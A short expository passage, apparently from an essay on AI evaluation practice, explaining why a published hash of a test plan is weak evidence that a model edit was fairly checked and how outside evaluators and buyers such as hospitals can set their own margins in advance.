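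A hash is weaker evidence for an edit than a registered plan is for a drug trial. A drug company can hardly run a large trial in secret and then register it as new, but a developer can privately test an edit in an afternoon, choose a margin it will pass, and only then publish the hash. The developer could also publish hashes of several plans and reveal only the plan that worked. An outside evaluator can prevent both by keeping a single dated plan and testing the edit on questions the developer has never seen.

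Buyers can also set their own margins. If the developer releases the result for every question, as Singh recommends, a hospital can apply a one-point margin to medical questions even though the developer declared three. Like the developer, the hospital should choose its margin before seeing the results, because a buyer who already wants the model has a reason to be lenient.
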